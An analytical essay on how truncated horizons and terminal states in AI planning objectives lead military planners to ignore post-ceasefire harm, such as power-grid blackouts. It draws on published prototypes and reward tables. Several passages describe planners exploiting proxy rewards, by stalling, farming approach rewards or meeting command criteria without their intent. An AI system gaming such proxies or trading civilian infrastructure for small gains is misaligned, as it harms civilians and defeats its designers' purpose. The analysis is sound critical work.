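# Episode boundaries and truncated horizons in AI planning objectives, applied to war

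## How planning algorithms represent time and endings

A planning algorithm picks actions by comparing the scores it predicts for them. The score covers a stretch of time called the horizon, and anything that happens later doesn't affect the choice. "Planner" here means any system that chooses actions to score well on an objective, whether it searches through possible futures, learns by trial and error, or is a language model with a goal in its prompt.

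Suppose a military staff gives a planner the task of ending the fighting in a war as quickly as possible. The planner loses one point for each day of fighting, and scoring stops on the day the fighting stops. One plan destroys the enemy's power stations on day 30, and the enemy gives up that same day. The other leaves the power stations alone and takes 40 days. The plans score −30 and −40, so the planner picks the bombing. The country's hospitals and water pumps then go without electricity for a year. Even an accurate forecast of this blackout would not change the planner's choice, because the score leaves out everything that happens after the fighting ends.

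### Rewards, returns and values

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. Time is divided into steps, which are days in the example. At each step the planner faces a state, which is a description of the situation, such as where the front line runs, what supplies remain and which power stations still work. A good state description contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future (researchers call this the Markov property). The planner takes an action, the situation changes, and the planner receives a reward, a single number for that step. Undesirable outcomes get negative rewards, so each day of fighting brings a reward of −1. A policy is the rule by which the planner picks an action in each state, and an episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

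What the planner tries to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set the two usual versions side by side. If the objective stops counting at step $T$, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

and if it never stops counting, the return is

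$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{t+1+k}$$

The sign $\sum$ adds up the terms for $k = 0, 1, 2$ and so on, so the second return starts like the first but has no last term. $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. The infinite sum generally needs a $\gamma$ below 1 to stay finite. The finite sum also works with $\gamma = 1$, in which case every day up to $T$ has the same weight and every day after $T$ has none. The infinite sum has no such cutoff, although a $\gamma$ below 1 can give distant years almost no weight.

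Suppose the objective in the example also subtracts 0.2 points for each day of blackout, starting the day after the bombing. If scoring still stops when the fighting does, the bombing plan still scores −30 and the slower plan −40. If scoring continues for another 365 days, the bombing plan loses a further 365 × 0.2 = 73 points and falls to −103 (with $\gamma = 1$), while the slower plan stays at −40 and now scores higher. The two calculations use the same war, forecast and daily blackout penalty, and differ only in $T$.

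The last term, the value of a state, is the return a planner can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. On the morning after the bombing, with a year of blackout ahead, the value is −73. Values let a planner judge a situation without playing it through to the end, because the value of today's state equals the expected reward for today plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of tomorrow's state.

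### Terminal states

A terminal state ends the episode. Researchers treat it as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields a reward of zero at every step. The bombing plan then produces thirty rewards of −1, followed by zeros at every later step. This convention lets the infinite formula apply to tasks that end, because adding zeros doesn't change the sum.

But assigning the terminal state a value of zero also ranks it against the other states. If every other reward in the task is negative, zero is the highest value available, so the terminal state is the best state in the model. A designer who marks the ceasefire as terminal therefore gives its aftermath the highest possible value, whichever plan led to it.

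The same algebra appears in robotics. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on training cars for agile driving, applies it to collisions, which commonly end a training episode. The learned value then estimates the return only up to the first crash, and any later rewards count as zero. How the planner responds depends on the sign of those missing rewards. If the car earns reward for progress along the road, a crash forfeits everything it could still have earned, so the zero works as a penalty. But if the planner receives only negative rewards, the zero is better than the rewards it would have received by continuing.

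### Termination and truncation

Some episodes end only because they reach a time limit set by the experimenter. Gymnasium, an open-source library that gives training programs a common interface to simulated tasks, distinguishes these endings from terminal states. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, define termination as a signal that depends on the state reached, typically success or failure at the task. Truncation depends on time and occurs when someone has chosen to stop an episode that could have continued.

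The library's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, defines the terms slightly differently. An episode is truncated when it ends because of a condition outside the task's definition, which can include a robot going out of bounds. A time limit that is part of the task counts as termination. A football match therefore terminates at the final whistle, while a simulated factory switched off after 1,000 steps to save computing time is truncated. When the time limit is part of the task, the state has to include the time remaining. Otherwise, as Pardo and colleagues explain, the planner receives the same state for two situations that differ only in the number of days left, even though their values differ.

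The distinction matters because most learning algorithms rely on bootstrapping: they use their own estimate of a later state's value in place of rewards they have not yet observed. After each step the program computes a target $y$ and nudges its estimate for the current state towards it. With $r$ for the reward just received, $s'$ for the next state and $V$ for the estimated value, the targets are:

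- at termination, $y = r$
- at truncation, and at every ordinary step, $y = r + \gamma V(s')$

On day 30 of the bombing plan, the reward is −1 and an accurate estimate of the next state's value is −73. The target is −1 if the ceasefire is a termination and −74 if it is a truncation. Over many episodes, this difference spreads back to the earlier decisions that led there, since each day's target includes the next day's value.

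Towers and colleagues illustrate the effect with a racing car that has to complete a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the car may cross the line on a course that would wreck it a moment later, because the task ends before the crash. If the finish is a truncation, the car has reason to drive as though the race continued, so it earns slightly less reward over the counted laps but drives more safely near the end.

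OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, reported both kinds of ending through a single signal named "done", and for years most users wrongly treated every "done" as a termination. In July 2022, one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a widely used learning algorithm, handled the difference correctly, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. Gymnasium now returns two separate signals, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls the distinction "the most consequential implementation detail".

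Training software in 2026 still has to handle terminations and truncations separately, and finding the right continuation value is awkward. Zehnder's *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for computing learning targets, sets the next state's value to zero at a termination and requires the user to supply a value at a truncation. The program cannot use the next entry in its records, because that entry belongs to the next episode. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) addresses the same problem in training legged robots, where the simulator by default exposes the state after the reset instead of the state just before it. In a war simulation, this error would value a ceasefire as if it were the first day of the next war. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, in which code bootstraps across a real terminal state and learns "fake continuation values". It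 adds that one-line bugs in these calculations often degrade learning without causing a crash.

The designer decides whether a ceasefire counts as a termination or a truncation. If the task definition lists "fighting has stopped" as success, the software will correctly report a termination, use the reward alone, and set the value of the aftermath to zero. No test of the code would flag an error, because the code implements the task definition correctly.

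### Search, trained policies and language models

Planners of different construction meet an ending in different places, and it takes different work to move it.

A search program with a depth limit starts from the current state and builds a tree of possible actions and the ways the situation might develop after each, up to a fixed number of steps. It adds up the rewards along each branch and picks the first action of the best one. At the depth limit it can add a terminal value, which is an estimate of everything that follows the last counted step. This is different from the value of a terminal state, which is always zero. With a limit of 30 days and no terminal value, the two plans in the example tie at −30, because the search never reaches the slower plan's last ten days of fighting or the bombing plan's year of blackout. Adding accurate estimates of −10 for the slower plan and −73 for the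 bombing plan brings the totals to −40 and −103. Search programs usually run again after each move, which moves the limit forward, so a consequence that was beyond the limit on day 1 may be within it on day 20. By then it may be too late to undo the action that caused it. An engineer can change the depth or the estimate without retraining anything, although a deeper search takes more computing time and a better estimate requires some way of producing it.

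When a policy is trained over episodes, the episode's ending affects the learning targets during training. The trained policy maps states to actions and need not calculate a return when someone uses it. The assumption about what follows a ceasefire is encoded in its parameters, where users cannot read it, and extending the horizon requires retraining. If every training episode stopped at the ceasefire, training included no days after one and did not shape what the policy would do then.

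A language model given a goal or a deadline in its prompt is a different case, because it has no explicit return for the task, though its training may well have had one. McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026) presents dialogue as an episodic task in which the state is what the speakers have said so far and the action is the next word or sentence. In much of this training, the episode is a single answer and the reward is a grade for that answer, so truncation means cutting the answer off. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes a first run in which a cap of 256 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cut off every answer before it was complete, so none could earn credit. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of answers exceeded the limit, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

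None of those rewards measures how long a war lasts. When an officer tells the model to end the fighting within 30 days at the lowest cost, the model need not contain a variable $T$ or a running sum of costs. An analyst can write a formula for the return on that task and use it to grade the model's plan. The formula describes the task, but the model may or may not have reasoned that way.

Experiments with smaller limits suggest that stating a limit in a prompt does not replace the objective used in training. *Engagement Process* (2026) tested models on problems whose prompts stated a budget of 1,000 tokens. A model trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens and rewarded only for correct answers reached an accuracy of 0.786, but only 0.284 of its answers were both correct and within the budget. A sister model trained with a cap of 16,000 tokens was about as accurate, at 0.782, but only 0.037 of its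 answers met both conditions.

Language models also struggle with limits in clock time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer. Models told the limit only at the start did not adapt to it reliably, and they often did much better when told the time remaining at each turn. They closed nearly every deal when the limit was a number of turns instead. *AgentTime* (2026) finds that language-model agents misjudge how long their own work will take, and that giving them timestamps is not enough to fix this.

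These tests involve tokens, seconds and hours, while a military campaign lasts months, but they show that a model's behavior can fail to follow a stated endpoint. In war planning, a model's plan might not keep to the 30 days. Its output might also mention the blackout unprompted, since the histories of war in its training text usually continue past the ceasefire.

### Terminal states and military end states

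Military planners use the similar term "end state" differently. A military end state is the set of conditions that commanders define as completing the military's part of a campaign. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) defines the end state of a whole engagement at the political level, as a statement of the conditions that make up "an acceptable concluding situation". For NATO operations, that statement is likely to come from the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body. The doctrine also uses "termination" to mean bringing an operation to a close. It pairs termination with transition, and notes that the process may continue after hostilities cease and include stabilisation and reconstruction.

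An end state in this sense describes a situation that is supposed to last. NATO wants it to be "self-regulating", so that it holds once the alliance's activities in the region have ceased. Whether it holds can only be judged over the following months and years, but a planning model leaves out everything after a terminal state. If a programmer enters the end state's conditions as a terminal state, the planner receives the full score on the first day they are met. A ceasefire that collapses a week later scores the same as one that lasts for decades. The model cannot represent the collapse, because an absorbing state leads only to itself.

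## Where a military planning system gets its end point

Judging by public documents, when a military planning system's objective stops at the end of combat, this usually results from ordinary design choices about which events earn points, what the simulator contains, what orders the planner receives, and how evaluators test the finished tool. The documents seldom show anyone deliberately deciding that nothing after the fighting will count.

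### Reward tables

Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, publishes one such scoring system in full. AGAMOTTO is a prototype that the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point is building to help the leader of a small unit plan an attack in a few hours. It takes friendly and enemy positions from mapping software that the Army already uses. A reinforcement-learning program then fights the attack repeatedly in a simulator, at 50 times normal speed, and has six hours to produce a course of action, the military term for a candidate plan. In the test scenario, two squads of about ten soldiers each, carrying small arms, meet in Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. The friendly squad's task is "attack to destroy", which means reducing the enemy force until it is ineffective. Corbett scores it as follows:

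| Event | Reward | Effect on the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy unit killed | +5 | Ends in success |
| Friendly squad killed | −5 | Ends in failure |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 | Continues |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 | Continues |
| Decision that moves closer to the enemy | +0.002 | Continues |
| Decision that moves away from the enemy | −0.0008 | Continues |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 | Continues |
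| 5,000 steps reached | 0 | Ends |

An episode's ending affects the score only when one side is destroyed. Reaching the step limit has no penalty, which gives a losing squad a reason to stall. The scoring has no entry for civilians or for damage to buildings. Buildings in the simulated village can affect the score only through the 0.002 penalty for running into an obstacle.

The prototype has not yet learned to win. After 3.8 hours of training, its rewards had leveled off at an average of 7.75 per episode, but the friendly squad had never destroyed the enemy unit. Corbett attributes this to the program settling too early on a mediocre set of paths. The point values in the table may help explain why it did. Killing ten soldiers and the unit they belong to earns 10 × 0.45 + 5 = 9.5 points. If the squad makes a decision at every step, it could earn 10 points from 5,000 rewards of 0.002 for moving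 closer, but a victory ends the episode and stops those rewards.

Scoring a squad attack only to the end of the fight is reasonable. The squad leader has a few hours to plan an attack on ten enemy soldiers. Higher headquarters chose the village, and headquarters and civilian agencies will deal with what happens there next month. Adding a year of reconstruction to the score would mostly add outcomes that the squad leader cannot influence. Stopping there suits a campaign badly, because a campaign planner chooses which towns to fight over and which power stations to hit, and it may have no planner above it whose objective covers what happens after the fighting.

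Army researchers had already used this form for a larger battle. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, built a brigade-scale attack called TigerClaw inside the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. The friendly force has to cross a wadi (a dry riverbed), neutralize the enemy and take control of certain places. The game's own scoring credited players with the value of their units and structures. The researchers replaced it with four entries:

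- +10 when a friendly unit crosses the wadi
- −10 when it retreats back across
- +10 for each enemy unit destroyed
- −10 for each friendly unit destroyed

Once the enemy is gone and every friendly unit is across, the planner cannot increase this score any further, even if the simulation has no terminal state and keeps running.

The entry for friendly losses shows that designers do add penalties when they see a need for them. Goecks and colleagues penalized losses because they were concerned that trained policies would sacrifice units whenever that raised the final score, and they warn that such a penalty is difficult to balance against the other goals. *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022), a later account of the same scenario, describes the enemy as occupying "a neutral city", but the four entries stayed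 the same, and none depends on the city's condition.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) reused the TigerClaw score, which had been used to train earlier planners, to evaluate plans written by a language model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model needed no training on the score. It received the mission, the terrain, a list of units and excerpts from military doctrine, and wrote courses of action within seconds. A person could send it corrections in plain English. Goecks and Waytowich ran each plan in the game and recorded its TigerClaw score and the casualties on both sides. The best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score, though it lost more friendly units than the earlier methods did. COA-GPT had no reward table of its own, but the researchers still judged its plans by one that stops awarding points when the fighting ends.

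### What the simulator contains

A designer can only score what the simulator represents. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, a system from Zhengzhou University in China, write out the contents of theirs. At each step $t$ the state of the battlefield is

$$S_t = \langle X_t, H_t, A_t, E_t \rangle$$

where $X_t$ holds the positions of the aircraft and air-defense units, $H_t$ their health, $A_t$ their remaining ammunition, and $E_t$ brief events such as shots and hits. Language models draft a plan for bombers and fighters to strike a defended target, and the simulator plays it out many times. The plan then receives a quality score:

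$$\text{PQS} = \lambda_1 \cdot \text{success} - \lambda_2 \cdot \text{losses} - \lambda_3 \cdot \text{deviation}$$

Success is the share of runs in which the plan destroys the core target. Losses combine the side's own destroyed aircraft with the ammunition it used, and deviation measures how far the aircraft strayed from their planned routes. The designer sets the three weights, the $\lambda$s. No choice of weights could subtract the power-station example's 0.2 points for each day of blackout, because $S_t$ includes no power grid and no days after the strike. An engineer would have to add both to the model before the score could count blackouts.

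The length of the simulated period matters as much as the list of objects. Goecks and colleagues also ran TigerClaw in OpSim, a military simulator that ranks plans by criteria such as casualties, equipment losses, ammunition and fuel. They note that 30 runs of the mission would take 240 hours in real time, or eight hours per run. An eight-hour simulation would miss a water shortage that begins in the second week, whatever the reward table contains.

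Simulators can cover more than combat. In the late 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a program called COMPOEX to help senior military and civilian leaders plan large campaigns. It linked separate models so that planners could examine political, economic and social effects alongside the fighting. Goecks and colleagues, who recount this history, say such tools are hard to maintain because each new element, even a new type of weapon, requires long and expensive manual work on the model. Machine learning appealed to them partly because it promised to avoid that work, but their own experiments used a game and a combat simulator, which again left out politics and economics.

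In its *SBIR* notice on battle planning, a call for proposals from small businesses, DARPA requests fast, simplified simulations that judge courses of action with "physics-informed, objective-based" loss functions, which are scores that the program tries to minimize. In answers to bidders, DARPA (2025) added that the simulations should handle red, blue and green courses of action evolving at the same time. Red is the enemy, blue is the friendly side, and green usually stands for host-nation or neutral parties, so the model could include at least some non-combatants. The Marine Corps has also funded conceptual models of civilian "pattern of life", meaning how ordinary people move about and behave, for its wargaming. A model of civilians makes it possible to count harm to them, but a designer still has to include that harm in the score and run the simulation long enough to observe it.

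### Orders and termination criteria

Even with a rich simulator, someone has to specify what the planner should achieve, and in a military organization that comes down the chain of command. American military planners use the term "termination criteria" for the conditions that must hold before a government ends an operation. Good criteria would give a programmer a better goal than "fighting has stopped", but commanders don't always have them.

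Micciche, a US Army strategist, complains in *Concluding Conflict* that policymakers concentrate on defeating enemy forces and winning individual battles, which hinders setting termination criteria and preparing for peace talks. In Micciche's account, General Tommy Franks, who oversaw the 2003 invasion of Iraq, boasted of leaving "the day after" to policymakers and attending only to "the day of". In Vietnam, Pentagon officials translated a policy of attrition into tasks such as killing more enemy troops or bombing certain targets. American forces carried out these tasks, collected large amounts of data on them and won every major battle, but the United States still lost the war. The Pentagon's measures, like an AI system's reward table, counted the results of combat and left out the purpose of the war.

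An AI planner can turn such an order directly into an objective. One US government solicitation from July 2026, summarized by the contract-search service Sweetspot, is for software to coordinate a swarm of at least 200 drones. Its technical requirements include "encoding Commander's Intent into a formal utility function". Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants, so in principle it can include the aftermath. If the statement is only "secure the port", a contractor who follows it faithfully will produce a function that gives the same score whether or not the port's cranes survive. Adding "and keep it working" would allow the contractor to include a term for a working port.

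A language model might notice the gap unprompted, but the COA-GPT experiments did not test for this. The model's mission was to cross the river, "destroy all hostile forces, and ultimately seize objective OBJ Lion East". Both rounds of scripted human feedback concerned which units should attack or hold which positions. The model was asked to explain why each plan was acceptable, meaning that it balanced cost and risk against the advantage gained, but Goecks and Waytowich measured cost only as lost units.

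Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 exercise in which Army strategists on a training course drafted US policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack with the help of Donovan, an AI system made by Scale AI. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the lead facilitator noticed that nobody had considered it. Donovan had not raised it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason its way to considerations that nothing in its input suggests. One exercise is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the model may have been an older one, since Donovan was running GPT-4o, released in 2024, in another wargame that month. The exercise does show that a planning staff can't rely on the model to supply what the order leaves out.

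### Commands inside a longer plan

People carry out large operations as a series of smaller orders, and each order can have its own end point. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built this way for MicroRTS, a simple war game used as a research testbed. One program, the strategist, picks commands such as "grow the economy", "build heavy units" or "go on the offensive". Another, the executor, controls the units. Each command opens a window with a success criterion and a deadline of 240 to 1,300 ticks, the game's unit of time. When the window closes, the executor usually receives 12 points for success, −8 if time ran out and −6 for an outright violation.

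The command to grow the economy, for instance, succeeds as soon as the number of workers rises by one, if that happens within 300 ticks. The reward stands even if the new worker dies a moment later. Leenders and colleagues point out that success applies to a single window and does not show that the executor followed the command for the rest of the game. Repeating an active command does not restart its deadline, which closes an obvious loophole.

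They do not let these small payments replace the larger goal. Training is meant to find the executor with the highest expected return from the game as a whole, which includes winning or losing, on one condition for each command $c$:

$$\rho_c \ge \tau_c$$ The success rate $\rho_c$ is the share of completed windows for command $c$ that end in success, and $\tau_c$ is the target for that rate, which was 0.8. The executor should therefore play the whole game as well as it can while following each command often enough. The strategist learns from wins and losses alone.

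In the experiments, the executor could fully carry out a command within its window and still lose the game. Leenders and colleagues started from the same mid-game position against coacAI, a scripted opponent that had won an earlier competition, and changed one command. When ordered to build light units, the executor won all 8 games. When ordered to build heavy units, it built only heavy units and lost all 8. In other cases the success rate was misleading. The command to go on the offensive met its criterion in 79% of windows during training, but issuing it did not move the army forward. The rate was high partly because the strategist could give this command only once an army existed, when the criterion was easy to meet anyway.

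In a real campaign, "disable the enemy's power grid by day 30" could be one such command. The program that carries it out is rewarded when the power goes off. The following year without working hospitals and water pumps falls in later windows, and is perhaps the responsibility of other organizations, so it doesn't reduce the program's reward. In MicroRTS, the result of the game partly corrects for this, because a strategist that keeps issuing harmful commands will lose and learn from it. A campaign planner needs an outer score that does the same. If that score also stops at the ceasefire, no layer of the system counts the harm that the blackout causes afterward.

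### How evaluators test planning tools

AGAMOTTO and TigerClaw are research projects. The Pentagon's main effort at higher levels is Thunderforge, which the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for adopting commercial technology, runs with Scale AI. Scale AI announced that Anduril and Microsoft would contribute and that the first users would be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. The planned uses include campaign development, theater-wide resource distribution and strategic analysis, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Taps Scale AI for Thunderforge Program to Accelerate DOD-Wide AI Use*. The aftermath of a war matters most in planning at this level. No public document found for this report shows what Thunderforge, the Maven Smart System (the Pentagon's AI software for targeting and battle management) or any other fielded strategic planner optimizes, though one may exist. Since Thunderforge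 relies on language models, it may have no explicit return to publish.

More is public about how people judge these tools, and that affects what developers build. People usually measure speed. In October 2026, the defense news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed a claim from the trade publication Breaking Defense that planning teams had completed mission analysis 36% faster in independent testing, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. The claim accompanied an item about a Scale AI e-book for senior military staff. The digest attributes the test only to "a leading defense research organization" and does not link to a report, so readers cannot check how the testers defined quality or which tool the teams used.

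Other trials use similar measures. In an experiment described in Small Wars Journal, a human staff needed about five hours for mission analysis, while a team of AI agents needed two, including an hour to set the agents up. The AI's problem and mission statements were clearer, more concise and closer to doctrine. Henley (2025) writes that in an Air Force experiment that year, the software made a recommendation in under ten seconds and came up with 30 times more options than people working without it.

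In mission analysis, a staff works out what its orders require before it develops any course of action. A test of mission analysis therefore ends well before the fighting starts and the plan's consequences appear. Speed is still reasonable to measure, and the best argument for measuring it, from Breaking Defense (2025), is that faster data work leaves headquarters staff more time to think. They could spend some of that time on the postwar period, but a tool can score well on speed even if they spend none of it that way.

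Playing a plan out is a more demanding test. In a wargame at the Army War College in July 2025, Wilcox and Metcalf watched a team adopt a plan from Donovan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team discovered the problem about thirty minutes into play, and one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The game revealed a flaw that a stopwatch would have missed, because the shortage took effect before the game ended. A flaw that took effect a year after the ceasefire would have gone unnoticed. Scale AI writes that agents working on Thunderforge will run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to validate courses of action. These will expose more flaws, but only those that appear before each simulation stops.

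The Pentagon has also made winning such games a formal criterion. In a 2026 notice reproduced on the contracting site G2Xchange, it sought an AI engine that generates better courses of action than expert human planners. The notice, issued under the same small-business program that DARPA uses, lists as its "paramount evaluation criterion" the "ability to defeat experienced red teams", groups that play the enemy. Two contract-search services list what appears to be the same notice. Sweetspot gives a deadline of June 24, 2026, and Govly names the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office as the sponsor.

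The mathematics in the notice narrows the objective further. It calls for approximate Nash equilibria in zero-sum games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is always the other's loss:

$$u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{red}} = 0$$

This equation requires the two sides' values to add up to zero, so it can't represent an outcome that is bad for both. Suppose a year of blackout is worth −73 points to each side, to the enemy because its people suffer and to the winner because it has to run the country. The total is −146, not zero. The designer could leave the blackout out, or count the enemy's loss as the winner's gain, which rewards bombing the power stations. The designer could also subtract 73 points from the winner's score and add 73 to the enemy's, but then the simulated enemy would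 have a reason to black out its own cities.

A zero-sum score is a fair approximation for a dogfight between two aircraft. But the notice requires the engine to scale from individual flight combat to operational-level scenarios with thousands of assets and "extended time horizons". A longer horizon could include the postwar months, but as long as the game stays zero-sum, a ruined country cannot count as a loss for both sides.

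## Costs that fall after the end of combat

AGAMOTTO, TigerClaw and IFPV score different events, but none scores anything that happens after the fight. In mathematical terms, all three objectives omit the post-combat term from a longer sum.

### The missing term

Suppose planning starts at step 0 and combat ends at step $T$. An objective that covers the war and everything after it has two parts:

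$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{k} R_{k+1} + \gamma^{T} V(S_T)$$

The sum adds up the rewards until combat ends. $S_T$ is the situation at that moment, and $\gamma^T$ discounts its value, $V(S_T)$, back to the start. The formula is the infinite return again, with everything after step $T$ gathered into one number. (If outcomes are uncertain, the planner maximizes the average of $J$ over the possible outcomes, and the argument stays the same.)

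An objective that stops at the end of combat keeps only the sum:

$$J_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{k} R_{k+1}$$

Deleting the last term is equivalent to setting $V(S_T)$ to zero for every situation in which combat could end. A country left with working hospitals and a functioning government then has the same value as one left with neither.

To see when this changes a decision, take two plans, A and B, which end combat at times $T_A$ and $T_B$ and leave behind situations worth $V^A$ and $V^B$. The true difference between them is

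$$J^A - J^B = \left(J_T^A - J_T^B\right) + \left(\gamma^{T_A} V^A - \gamma^{T_B} V^B\right)$$

A planner with the shortened objective calculates only the first bracket. It picks the worse plan whenever the second bracket has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. If the second bracket is close to zero, leaving it out does no harm. This is roughly the case for a squad leader using AGAMOTTO, whose choice of route probably makes little difference to the village a year later.

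If the first bracket is zero, the two plans tie, no matter what follows them. The planner then chooses between them arbitrarily, for example by taking the one its search found first.

### A shorter war with a worse aftermath

The following example uses invented numbers and no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$. The numbers are costs, and the lower total wins.

Plan A destroys the power grid and breaks up the local police. It takes 4 months of fighting at a cost of 10 a month, and the aftermath costs 3 a month for 60 months. Plan B leaves both intact. It takes 7 months of fighting, also at 10 a month, and the aftermath costs 1 a month for 60 months.

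| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Combat | 4 × 10 = 40 | 7 × 10 = 70 |
| Aftermath | 60 × 3 = 180 | 60 × 1 = 60 |
| Total | 220 | 130 |

Plan A has lower losses than Plan B during combat, 40 against 70, so it ranks first if scoring stops when combat does. Its losses afterward are 120 higher than Plan B's, which puts Plan B first when scoring covers both periods, with total losses of 130 against 220.

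The planner that picks A has correctly forecast a shorter war, which has some value. If both aftermaths lasted only 12 months, A would cost 76 in total and B 82, so A would be the better plan. B is better in the example because its milder aftermath costs 2 less a month, which offsets its extra 30 in combat costs after 15 months.

A designer might fix the problem by scoring both plans up to a set date. The date then has to be late enough:

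| Scoring stops at the end of | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 40 | 70 | A |
| Month 12 | 64 | 75 | A |
| Month 17 | 79 | 80 | A |
| Month 18 | 82 | 81 | B |
| Month 24 | 100 | 87 | B |

Counting only the first year of the war and its aftermath would therefore still give the wrong answer, but counting the first 18 months would give the right one, even though most of the aftermath comes later.

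In the first row, where scoring stops at the ceasefire, the planner's choice of plan also determines how much time counts. During months 5 to 7, plan A's aftermath costs 9 and plan B's fighting costs 30. The objective includes B's 30 but not A's 9, because the episode has already ended under plan A.

### Small gains and large losses

The example compares two finished plans. A planner that can adjust a plan piece by piece does more damage because it can trade away each asset separately.

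Suppose a planner can bomb four power stations, and each one it destroys shortens the fighting by less than the one before. Each station destroyed also adds 6 to the costs after combat.

| Station | Combat cost saved | Cost added after combat | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | Saves 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | Costs 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | Costs 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | Costs 5 |

A planner with the full objective bombs a station only if that saves more than 6 points in combat, so it bombs only the first. A planner whose objective ends with combat bombs a station if that saves any points in combat. It bombs all four, which saves 18 points in combat and loses 24 afterward. It would also bomb a fifth station to save a hundredth of a point, even if that left the country without electricity for ten years.

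Such a planner will generally sacrifice anything that is valuable only after $T$ for any gain before $T$. If the advancing army needs a bridge in month 3, the planner protects it until then. A civil service, a harvest or the goodwill of the population may be of no use to an army during the fighting, in which case the objective includes no penalty for losing it.

The planner has no reason to destroy things for their own sake, though. If bombing a power station brings no military benefit, bombing it and sparing it otherwise score the same, so even a small penalty counted against bombing is enough to spare it. IFPV's score, for example, subtracts points for ammunition, so the planner would leave a militarily useless station alone. It would lose this protection as soon as it had some small military use.

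Better planning makes the problem worse because a planner that searches more plans can find more ways to make small gains before $T$, and the shortened objective does not penalize those with terrible consequences after $T$.

### End effects in economic planning

Economists and operations researchers met this problem long before anyone applied machine learning to war plans. A typical national planning model divides each year's output between consumption, which people enjoy now, and investment, which produces more output later. The model has to end at some point, perhaps after 20 years. The resulting plan stops investing and runs down the country's capital as the last year approaches, because the model's objective gives no value to factories that remain afterward.

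Suppose the score is total consumption over 20 years. A machine costs 10 units of consumption and adds 3 units a year, starting the year after its purchase. A machine bought in year 16 works for four years and returns 12 units, so it is worth buying, but one bought in year 17 returns only 9. The planner therefore buys no machines in the last four years, even though they would be good purchases because the country will continue to exist after year 20.

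In the simplest models, where people can also consume existing capital, the best plan satisfies

$$p \cdot K = 0$$

$K$ is the capital left after the last year, and $p$ is the extra score from consuming one more unit in that year. People can nearly always use a little more, so $p$ is above zero. $K$ must then be zero, which means the optimal plan uses up all the capital by the end of the last year.

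Operations researchers call such distortions end effects. Richard Grinold's 1983 paper *Model Building Techniques for the Correction of End Effects in Multistage Convex Programs* addresses them in a broad class of mathematical planning models that choose actions over a series of periods. One family of corrections puts a value on whatever capital remains at the end.

Modellers can also lengthen the horizon. If the model runs for 30 years, a machine bought in year 17 has 13 years to work and returns 39, so the planner buys it. The gap in investment moves to years 27 to 30. A government that needs decisions only for the next ten years can use that part of the plan and discard the rest. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow gave a theoretical reason in 1958 why this can work. In the growth models they studied, the best long plan spends most of its time near one path of steady growth, which they compared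 to a turnpike, and leaves it only near the end, so the early years depend very little on where the plan stops.

A military staff can't discard the last part of its plan, because it intends to carry out the campaign up to the ceasefire. The damage may also come at the beginning. In an economic model, any neglect of investment shows up in the final years, where an analyst can spot the pattern, but Plan A could call for destroying the power grid on the first night of the war, and the timing would not look suspicious.

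### Deferred and omitted costs

A longer horizon can bring in deferred costs, which the objective would include if they came earlier, but not omitted costs, which the objective leaves out whenever they occur.

A cost is deferred if the same event would change the score before the ceasefire, and omitted if it would not. Under the objective that subtracts one point for each day of fighting, a war that restarts two years after the ceasefire is a deferred cost, because fighting before the ceasefire loses points. The year-long blackout is an omitted cost, because a day without electricity never loses a point, even during the war. If the designer subtracts 0.2 points for each day of blackout, the part after the ceasefire becomes a deferred cost.

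Deferred and omitted costs therefore need different fixes. To count a deferred cost, the designer has to extend the scoring period and keep the simulation running after the ceasefire. If the ceasefire remains an absorbing state, the simulated war can never restart, and ten more years of scoring will add only zeros. To count an omitted cost, the designer has to add a new entry to the score and often a new object to the simulator, such as the power grid that IFPV lacks.

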